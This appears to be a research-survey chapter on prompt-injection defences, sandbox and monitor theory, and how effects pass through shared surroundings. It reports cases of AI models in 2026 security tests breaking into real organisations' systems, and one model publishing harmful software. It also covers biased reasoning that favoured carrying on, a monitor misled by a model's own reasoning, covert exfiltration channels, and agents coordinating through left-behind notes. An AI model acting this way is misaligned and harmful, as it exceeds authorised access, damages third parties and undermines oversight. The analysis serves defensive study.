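In a model with a real data input, data tokens would be marked as data from the first layer. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues built such a model in *ASIDE* (March 2025) by changing the embeddings. Their method leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original but is perpendicular to it, and the model needs no new adjustable numbers. The model then goes through ordinary training on about 52,000 tasks, with no examples of attacks.

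The operator's software decides which tokens to rotate. An email service, for example, would mark every incoming message as data, and no wording in a message could undo the rotation. The table gives scores for four of the six models tested. "Usefulness" is again the share of extra instructions a model carries out when they are in the right place.

| Model | Separation, ordinary design | Separation, ASIDE | Usefulness, ordinary design | Usefulness, ASIDE |
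|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Separation improved in all six models, by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points. Mistral 7B gained the most, but its usefulness fell from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a fragile measure, since Mistral did slightly better on a second test of usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B's usefulness also fell, by about seven points.

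ASIDE made attacks less successful but did not stop them. On one benchmark, the average success rate of instructions hidden in ordinary text fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, and that of instructions hidden in code fell from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent. Results did not change on another benchmark, which tests whether users can persuade a model to break a simple rule. The rotation seems to be responsible for part of the improvement. When the researchers gave hidden instructions the embeddings of real instructions without changing their words, the model carried them out almost twice as often.

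Later designs have gone further in the same direction. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a model that is told the origin of every passage by labels from the surrounding software. The attackers in its tests had full access to the model and tuned their text over 2,000 steps. Their success rate fell from 50.7 to 1.4 per cent with one method and from 47.8 to 0.9 per cent with another. That is a large improvement, but a success rate of about 1 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can send a few hundred emails.

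Other recent work has found drawbacks. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to a model that reasons at length before answering, and reports that the model became worse at calling tools. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) compares published defences and finds that better separation generally comes with lower usefulness. The exceptions are GPT-4 with its chosen prompt and the paper's own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

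### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of improvement inside an ordinary model can make it perfectly safe from prompt injection. Their paper, from June 2026, concerns decisions with consequences outside the text, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. It requires these decisions to depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and not on how someone has written it. Pant and colleagues call this property *Semantic-Faithful Control*:

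if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Here s is the trusted instruction, u and u′ are two versions of the untrusted text, and C gives the probability of each decision. A model may refuse a harmful request and accept a harmless one, but it must not accept the harmful request just because someone has changed its spelling or added meaningless characters.

The property does not depend on who wrote the text. An agent that obeyed every command on every web page, whatever the wording, would satisfy the equation and be completely open to prompt injection. A model with Semantic-Faithful Control might therefore still fail to keep instructions apart from data. This is no objection to the theorem, since Pant and colleagues treat the property as a minimum requirement.

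The argument begins with a classifier that sees only the model's internal states and has to say whether each one came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

½(1 − TV)

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of internal states. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible state. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The best classifier always picks the likelier source, so it makes mistakes only on states that both kinds of text can produce. If TV is 0.98, the lowest possible error is ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Among 10,000 passages, half of them trusted, even the best classifier would make about 100 mistakes.

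An attacker would look for passages that cause such mistakes, so the error rate in an attack could be much higher than 1 per cent. Equal numbers of trusted and untrusted passages are also unrealistic for an agent that reads hundreds of web pages for one request. If only 1 passage in 100 is trusted, a classifier that labels everything untrusted has an error rate of 1 per cent but rejects every real instruction.

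The second step shows that untrusted text reaches the model's decisions. To produce its next token, a model takes a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, some trusted and some untrusted. The untrusted part of the sum can't be zero everywhere, because a model that gave no weight to a document couldn't answer questions about it.

The third step is that the same content has endless versions, including paraphrases, translations and unusual encodings, and developers can train and test a model on only finitely many of them. Correct decisions on the ones it was trained and tested on don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working entirely inside the shared calculation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control for every input.

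### What the theorem leaves open

The formula for the classifier's error is standard mathematics, but it rules out a perfect classifier only if the two distributions overlap. The distributions of single embeddings do overlap, since "the" has the same embedding everywhere. This overlap matters little, because no sensible defence would try to tell where a word came from without looking at the words around it. A model's later states reflect the surrounding words, and Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these states overlap too.

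They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 passages from operators' instructions with 300 from users' messages. The difference between the two groups was greatest at layer 8 and then shrank towards the output. But they measured the maximum mean discrepancy rather than the total variation distance, and the maximum mean discrepancy can be small even when two distributions don't overlap.

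The experiments with ASIDE suggest that the overlap can be very small, at least when a model is designed to reduce it. A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 per cent accuracy at ASIDE's first layer, even though half of the test prompts had an instruction in the place of the data. This shows that using one network for both kinds of text doesn't make overlap inevitable, though a perfect score on a few hundred prompts doesn't prove that the overlap is zero for every possible text.

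The last lines of the proof contain a second gap. The third step establishes that training on some examples doesn't *certify* a model's behaviour on the others. The conclusion that the equation *fails* for some pair of texts doesn't follow from this. Testing an addition program on a thousand sums doesn't certify it for all the others, but the program may still be correct. A trivial counterexample to the conclusion is a model whose final layer multiplies everything by zero. It gives the same probabilities for every text, so it satisfies the equation, although it is useless in practice.

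In their own experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two models. The injections changed the length and wording of the models' refusals, so untrusted text did affect the output, but both models still refused every time. Their evidence of real failures comes from other researchers' attacks, in which adding a meaningless string of characters made several models comply with requests they had refused. Those attacks are good evidence against the models tested, but they can't show that every possible model would fail.

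Training and testing alone can't prove that an ordinary model will never follow an injected instruction. Someone might still prove it for a particular model by analysing its weights, or build a model differently. Pant and colleagues exclude three designs from their argument: models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose internal connections block untrusted text from certain calculations, and systems in which a program outside the model authorises each action.

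### Instructions that an agent should follow

Perfect separation would also stop agents from doing much of what people want from them. A developer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to find the manual and follow the steps. The agent learns to use a new tool by reading its maker's description, and it may find its next task in a colleague's bug report. These documents all come from outside the user's request, and they all contain instructions for the agent to follow. In the deleted-table case, the agent fetched a page of setup advice in order to use it.

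Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases from their experiments and studied only a *closed* setting, in which everything from the user is data. In an *open* setting, the user's text may contain valid instructions as long as they don't conflict with the operator's. Mistakes are harder to diagnose there, because the model may have confused the two sources or failed to detect the conflict.

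Even an agent that should never obey a document often has to preserve the commands in it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a product review that includes a command to ignore all the other reviews. A translation program should translate that command, while a program that summarises the reviews should not let it influence the summary. Most tests of prompt injection check only whether the model obeyed, so a model that silently deletes the command gets a perfect security score.

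SecFid, a benchmark that Hermon and colleagues published in June 2026, distinguishes three ways a model can handle text inserted into a document. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a document that names two, and someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that *executes* the question answers "California", one that *processes* it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that *ignores* it lists only the original two. Security is the percentage of cases in which the model doesn't execute the inserted text, and fidelity is the percentage in which it doesn't ignore it.

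None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both, over 1,168 examples. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5 per cent, with a security of only 47.8. The most secure combinations reached 99.3 per cent security but only 71.0 to 73.9 per cent fidelity. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that equally secure defences can treat the text very differently:

| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
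|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100 because a model can both process a question and answer it, and some outputs fit no category. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the real instruction over answers that follow the injected one. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially tuned tokens to the input. Both nearly eliminate execution, but DefensiveTokens does so largely by making the model skip the text.

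The pattern also appeared when the inserted text came from a tool. In 252 such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity was between 53.2 and 72.6 per cent. The inserted texts were fixed in advance, so the absence of attacker tool calls doesn't mean the models would withstand an attacker who adapts.

How much of this loss is acceptable depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues calculate that a system should drop a suspicious passage when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

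C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing a harmless passage and C_sec is the cost of obeying a harmful one. Suppose that a passage has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. For a translation service, losing a passage might cost 9 units and obeying one might cost 1, which gives a threshold of 90 per cent, so the service should keep the passage. For an agent that makes payments, the costs might be 1 and 99. The threshold is then 1 per cent, and the agent should drop the same passage.

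The loss can be partly avoided, though. Hermon and colleagues gave the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B further training that rewarded processing inserted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. On a document-editing task left out of that training, the share of inserted texts the model processed rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, while it still executed fewer than 1 per cent.

### A definition of command–data separation

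Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, define separation as a property of the whole system, including the software around the model. A system has *command–data separation* if a trusted part of it classifies every input as either command or data, and the classification meets three conditions:

- *Unforgeability.* The classification depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed feature of how the system represents the input, and not on the meaning of the text.
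- *Verification before execution.* The system can check the classification before it acts, and nothing an attacker sends can change it.
- *Non-bypass.* No input classified as data can cause an operation that the system reserves for commands.

Databases have had something like this for decades. A program can send a database the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database doesn't have to infer from the text whether the name is a command. A model that relies on wording fails the first condition, because if an outsider writes exactly the sentence the operator would have written, a rule based only on the text has to treat the two alike. Bhattarai and Vu make a more general version of this argument, but note that it doesn't mean every deployment will be successfully attacked.

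ASIDE can meet the first two conditions, since the operator's software assigns the labels and can check them before the model runs. It fails the third, because some injected instructions still succeed. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs to which their theorem doesn't apply, because outsiders can't forge its labels. But even an unforgeable label is only an input to the later layers, which may still treat data as instructions. Bhattarai and Vu would meet the third condition with a reference monitor outside the model.

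Even a system that met all three conditions might have let the table be deleted. The developer's request authorised saving a file, and the web page, which counts as data, only supplied a line of that file. To prevent the deletion, the operator would have had to reserve a narrower operation, such as saving a file that contains a command to delete data.

### Whose instruction did the agent follow?

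In the deleted-table case, the agent used the web page's command while following the developer's request, so it is true both that it followed the developer's instructions and that it followed the web page's. Which description to choose depends on how much the developer had delegated. If the developer told the agent to set up the database exactly as the page recommends, they adopted the page's commands, including the one nobody read. If they asked only for some tidying and left the agent to look for advice, they may have adopted only that goal. The files, labels and log entries could be identical in both cases apart from the wording of the request.

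A record of where each passage came from would help an investigator, but it would show only that the page was in the context when the agent wrote the file, not that the agent got the command from the page. Commands for clearing out old data are common, so the model could have produced this one from its training. Once the model has rewritten a passage, the record may also no longer show where it came from. Bhattarai and Vu describe *provenance laundering*, in which a guess in one document becomes a fact in a summary and then an assumption in an analysis. A command can gain authority in the same way. If the agent had copied the page's advice into its notes, it would have found the command among its own plans in a later run.

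Designers disagree about how to label a model's own replies. According to *Heads of Security*, the original version of ASIDE treated them as data, while the version the paper adopted for its main comparison rotates only material from outside. Treating replies as data gives an agent's plan no more authority than a web page, but exempting them means a sentence from a web page can become an instruction as soon as the agent repeats it.

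## What can a sandbox guarantee?

If a company can't rely on a model to ignore instructions in a web page, it has to plan for an agent that tries anything its permissions allow. A sandbox restricts the agent regardless of what it has read. How much it protects depends on which influences it blocks, a question computer scientists began studying about fifty years ago for ordinary programs.

### The confinement problem

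When a customer gives private data to somebody else's program, the program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program while it runs so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. A *storage channel* is a file or other store that the confined program can write to and an unconfined program can read. A *legitimate channel* is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, whose amount might depend on the customer's data. A *covert channel* is a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication.

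Programs that share a computer can reveal information to each other, because one program's use of a shared resource may affect what another program observes. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a channel of this kind is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so an auditor who looks only for faults may never find it. Closing the channel can also slow the computer down, since efficient sharing creates it.

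Lampson thought that the designer of an operating system would have to list every channel and then block each one, but he doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. The designer of a sandbox can therefore guarantee only that the listed channels are blocked.

Covert channels matter most once the easier routes are closed. An agent with unrestricted internet access can send a file directly to an outsider. The attacker hid Claude Code's secret keys in address lookups because the more obvious routes were guarded.

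### Noninterference

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a standard that doesn't depend on a list of channels. Under their definition of *noninterference*, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees:

out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every sequence w

Here w is the sequence of both groups' actions, purge(w) is that sequence with the first group's actions deleted, and out is what the second group observes. For a system that behaves partly at random, as most language-model agents do, the comparison is between probabilities.

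In the deleted-table case, the first group is the coding agent and the second is anyone who looks at the database. In the full sequence, the agent saves its file, the build job runs and the table disappears. In the purged sequence, the build job runs without the agent's file and the table is still there. The results differ, so the agent interfered with the database, but the container's reference monitor did not make this comparison.

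Strict noninterference would make most AI systems useless. Suppose an AI reads contracts and tells a lawyer whether each one is safe to sign. If we delete the AI's actions, the lawyer's screen stays blank. Strict noninterference would require the screen to stay blank when the AI is running too.

The law firm could instead require noninterference only between the AI and certain observers, such as the people who use the payroll system. But if the lawyer follows the AI's advice and signs a contract that changes somebody's pay, the AI has still affected the payroll. The firm has to permit some influence that passes through a person and rely on that person's judgement.

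### What twenty verdicts can carry

The firm can also narrow the channel to the lawyer. Suppose the AI may answer only yes or no, and it reviews twenty contracts. Each verdict has two possible values, so the number of possible sequences is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The verdicts can therefore carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 messages that a sender and a receiver agreed on in advance. If the lawyer checks fifteen of the verdicts and rejects any that are wrong, the AI can choose freely only on the other five, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible messages. The calculation covers only the verdicts themselves, so anything else the lawyer can notice about them, such as when they arrive, could add to the total.

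A limit of this size protects large secrets much better than small ones. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, so leaking it would take 400,000 batches of twenty verdicts, while a 128-bit encryption key would take only seven. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the harm a message can do, because a single wrong "yes" might commit the firm to a ruinous contract. A working sandbox limits an AI's influence, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining influence is acceptable.

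### Rules that a monitor can enforce

The gatekeeper discussed earlier had to predict what a program would do, which no method can do correctly for every program. A monitor that watches the program as it runs doesn't need to predict anything, because it can stop the program just before a forbidden step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which policies such a monitor can enforce.

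Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two conditions on a rule. The program's actions, in sequence, must be enough to show whether it has complied, and a sequence that complies must contain nothing bad at any point. A rule that meets both conditions is a *safety property*, which has the form "this never happens".

One such rule is that an agent must never send a message after reading the salary file. The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read the file. It allows every message until the agent reads it, and afterwards it stops the agent at the first attempt to send one.

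A sandbox can't enforce a rule that the agent must *eventually* delete its copies of customers' data just by monitoring the agent and stopping it. No finite log can prove a violation, because the agent might still delete the copies later, and stopping the agent would prevent it from deleting them.

Secrecy is also outside the class, but for a different reason. Suppose a file contains a secret 0 or 1, and two programs each read the file and print a digit.

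| Secret in the file | Program A prints | Program B prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose program A reveals nothing about a secret and program B reveals the secret. If the secret is 1, both programs produce the same log, so a monitor that sees only this log can't tell them apart. Checking noninterference requires comparing different runs of a program, but the monitor has only one.

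The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that it can check. The ban on messages after reading the salary file stops leaks through messages, though it also blocks a harmless note about lunch. Monitors that can hold back an action or insert one of their own can enforce more policies than Schneider's class contains. For example, such a monitor could hold a payment until the matching invoice arrives, then release both together.

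A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it can't prevent the bad event. Basin et al. therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those that it can only observe. If an agent has to report within ten minutes, the monitor can observe the deadline passing but can't prevent it. In the deleted-table case, "the table is never deleted" is a safety property that a monitor at the database could have enforced. The container's monitor could not have enforced it, even with a live view of the database, because it didn't control the build job.

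### Influence outside the wiring diagram

Any proof about a sandbox applies to a description of the machine, and the description may leave something out. Two experiments with electronic circuits illustrate this.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit occupied 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. A program generated random wirings, tested each one on the physical chip, and made altered copies of the best, over thousands of generations. The final circuit worked well, and Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding the outputs of individual cells constant. Some cells had no path to the circuit's output through the chip's normal wiring, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. They probably affected their neighbours through electromagnetic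 coupling or the shared power supply.

An engineer with only the wiring diagram could have given a valid proof that those cells had no effect on the output, but the conclusion would have been false of the real chip. Thompson found their influence by changing the cells and measuring what happened, which doesn't require knowing in advance how they affect the output.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had tried to evolve circuits that produced a regular oscillation, and that some of the successful ones were radios. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experimenters had treated the board as the whole system, but the output also depended on those computers.

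Both searches kept whatever scored well, whether or not it used ordinary wiring. The circuits were small, so they don't show that a software agent could use a server's hardware in the same way, but they do show that a thorough search for a high score can find paths that a designer left out of the model. Proofs that an operating system is correct can also miss such paths, because they assume that the processor behaves as specified.

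### Sandboxes for AI systems in 2026

The framework by Singh and colleagues, published in June 2026, makes some of these assumptions part of the specification. It describes a sandbox as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U, E and B are the system, environment and boundary described earlier. C is the range of inputs and disturbances that the tester can apply, M is the means of measuring what happens, I is the means of intervening, and A is the stored evidence. R is the *residual risk*, which includes whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls.

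One example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The system is the robot's controller, and the environment combines a simulated warehouse with a real gripper that handles a real load. A guarded work area and a separate section of the network form the boundary. If the gripper pushes too hard, a safety relay activates. The residual risk includes contact with people, which the test doesn't represent, and combinations of delays that nobody tried.

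Singh and colleagues then list fifteen kinds of evidence and say that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind it depends on. Excellent evidence that the robot stayed inside its work area can't make up for poor evidence that the simulated warehouse resembles a real one.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) describes a sandbox for everyday work on a developer's Mac, whereas Singh and colleagues define one for testing. SideKernel runs a coding agent in a *microVM*, a small virtual computer with its own operating-system kernel. A container, by contrast, shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. To reach the Mac from a microVM, an agent would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual computer.

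Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox. The design is the same whether the agent has followed a prompt injection or made a dangerous mistake. It has two boundaries, which protect against different threats.

| | South boundary | North boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the other side | The developer's own computer | Other machines, including the internet |
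| What it protects | The computer's running software and the files not shared with the sandbox | Data inside the sandbox, and outsiders whom the agent might attack |
| Direction of the threat | From the sandbox outwards | Both ways |

The south boundary excludes shared files, but a developer normally shares a project folder so that the agent can work on it. If the developer later runs a script from that folder, the script can act on the Mac, much as the build job acted on the database.

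Many developers have no such boundary. In an informal survey by Prasakis of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40 per cent ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents mainly through personal and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### A simulation with a live connection

A sandbox can also fail because the boundary people describe isn't the one they built. This happened in several tests of AI models in 2026. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. The security company Irregular built the environments for the Anthropic and Google cases.

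Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company told its Claude models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models gained access to the systems of three real organisations without permission. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

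In the exercise that Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* discusses most fully, the prompt gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network but didn't specify where the models had to stop looking. Telling a model where its target should be doesn't necessarily tell it that everything else is out of bounds. The fictional company in that exercise also shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks names for such overlaps but missed this one. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because someone could register a matching web address after an earlier check.

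### Checking 141,006 runs

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found the three incidents in six of them. It selected these runs using incomplete knowledge of which environments had a connection.

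*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review missed it because the search had left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff found those records in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

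Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete. A small trial before the tests probably wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a trial of 500 runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing any incidents. Checking the network for an open connection would have been much quicker than waiting for a model to use one.

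### Models that stopped and models that carried on

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had gained access to the systems of three companies during tests in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model wasn't supposed to be able to go online, and that the fictional company again had the same name as a real one. Across all the cases, including Google's, the models responded to the real systems in quite different ways.

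| Model | What it took the real systems to be | How the activity ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model tried eight times to abandon the task, then ran out of its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out |
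| Anthropic's internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Part of the test, until it realised the companies were real | The model stopped |

Two models stopped of their own accord, but only after they had gained access. Raftari argues that stopping at that point can't replace checking authorisation beforehand. It may also be unreliable, and the research model may have stopped in the original run by luck. When Anthropic reran that model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten further actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns.

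The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, worked out that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model then searched for other ways to reach the target and broke into a third party's machine. A working way to quit may be an effective safeguard. When Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone.

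In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had received false information about the network. By September it had also found fault with the models' behaviour. They had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task.

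The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement about only around 1 per cent. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but hardly changed its actions. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright, in a line of text, that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of the reruns.

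Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, so further evidence of that made little difference. Its behaviour depended more on whether it thought it had permission. It acted against the target in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, but in about 23 per cent when the target displayed a notice forbidding access, and never when the operator directly forbade it. Irregular doesn't think the incident it discusses reveals anything notable about a particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about ability, but it doesn't explain why models with similar abilities stopped at different points.

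A monitor can also fail if it relies on the model's description of where the boundary is. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Without this reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

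A monitor that controls every outgoing connection can enforce the rule that test machines never contact an address outside a fixed list, because that rule is a safety property. Once enforced, the rule holds regardless of what a model believes. Anthropic thinks the four incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Raftari adds that testers need to verify the boundary while the agent is running, since an assumption made beforehand may be wrong.

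Testers can't cut off the connection when a test requires the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A check for an open connection would have found only the access the testers meant to give. They would have needed an enforceable rule about which sites the model could use and what it could do there.

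## What happens when effects travel through shared surroundings?

A sandbox can check each request when an agent makes it, but the effects of a permitted request may continue long after the agent has stopped. The configuration file in the deleted-table case sat in the repository for ten hours before it did harm. A system's output can have later effects through at least four routes: files and memory that a later run reads, programs that act on the output, people who respond to it, and later models that learn from it.

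### Notes that outlive a run

A file that an agent leaves behind serves as memory if a later run of the same agent reads it, or as a message if a different agent does, even if the agent that wrote it intended neither. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents with no tool for talking to each other left notes in a shared system, usually as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, realised they could use the same system to collaborate, and did so.

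Discarding the container after each run, as NVIDIA advises, clears only what is inside it. A limit on how much each run can pass on, like the one on the law firm's twenty verdicts, restrains a group of runs only if someone also limits how many can write to the same place.

### Programs with permissions of their own

The build job could delete the table because it had a database password that the agent lacked. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. An agent's own permissions are therefore a poor guide to what it can bring about. A better guide would also include the permissions of every program that acts on its output, directly or indirectly. Raftari similarly argues from the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published that security boundaries have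 to include the programs downstream.

A request to read a web page can leave a record that others can see. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key, and the university's public statistics page displayed them in a log. A rule that lets agents read the web but not write to it works only if websites keep their visitors' requests private.

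### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can carry an effect further without running any program. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcome it is about. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, they come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model θ is in use, and the model's average error is its *performative risk*:

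PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is an observed outcome, ℓ measures how badly the model predicted it, and E is the average.

Suppose a supermarket chain publishes a forecast of how much bottled water it will sell before a storm. Shoppers would buy 10,000 bottles without a forecast, but a high forecast makes them worry about empty shelves, so sales are 10,000 bottles plus half the forecast. After each storm, the chain refits its model so that the next forecast equals the latest sales.

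| Storm | Forecast | Sales | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After many storms | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves each time, and the forecast settles at 20, the solution of f = 10 + f/2. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model. Of the 20,000 bottles sold, 10,000 were sold because of the forecast.

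Refitting settles here because shoppers respond fairly weakly. If each bottle in the forecast added 1.2 bottles to sales, the forecasts would go 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that refitting converges when ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how smoothly the error changes. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition is ε < 1.

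A monitor that checked only accuracy would show steady improvement while the forecast's influence on shoppers grew from nothing to 10,000 bottles. The final figures would be the same if shoppers wanted 20,000 bottles and ignored the forecast. The chain could tell the two cases apart by publishing a different forecast. With a forecast of 16,000, sales would be 18,000 if shoppers respond as described and 20,000 if they ignore it.

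The stable forecast isn't always the one with the lowest error. Suppose that higher forecasts also make shoppers more erratic, so that sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of one fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 20 is right on average, with a mean squared error of 16. A forecast of about 17.2 is too low, since sales then average 18.6, but its mean squared error is only 13.8 because sales vary less. Simple refitting would still end at 20, because it ignores the forecast's effect on sales. A system that learned how its forecasts affect shoppers, and was scored on accuracy, would be rewarded for steering them towards predictable behaviour.

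### Traits that pass through numbers

A model's output can also end up in another model's training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) whether a trait can spread this way through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it in various ways to name its favourite animal.

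The student, a GPT-4.1 nano model, chose owls about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and the filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the teacher's remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

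A toy network with two weights, a and b, helps explain how this could happen. Suppose its answers to number puzzles depend on a + b, while its preference for owls depends on b alone. Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Someone then raises the teacher's b to 1, which gives it a preference for owls. The teacher's puzzle answers now reflect a total of 1, so a student that learns to copy them has to raise its own total to 1. Standard training raises both weights equally, so the student ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It has picked up half of the teacher's preference for owls without seeing anything about owls.

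Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's step. In a student with a different internal arrangement, a preference for owls might depend on a weight that plays no part in number puzzles. In their experiments, traits generally didn't pass between different underlying models.

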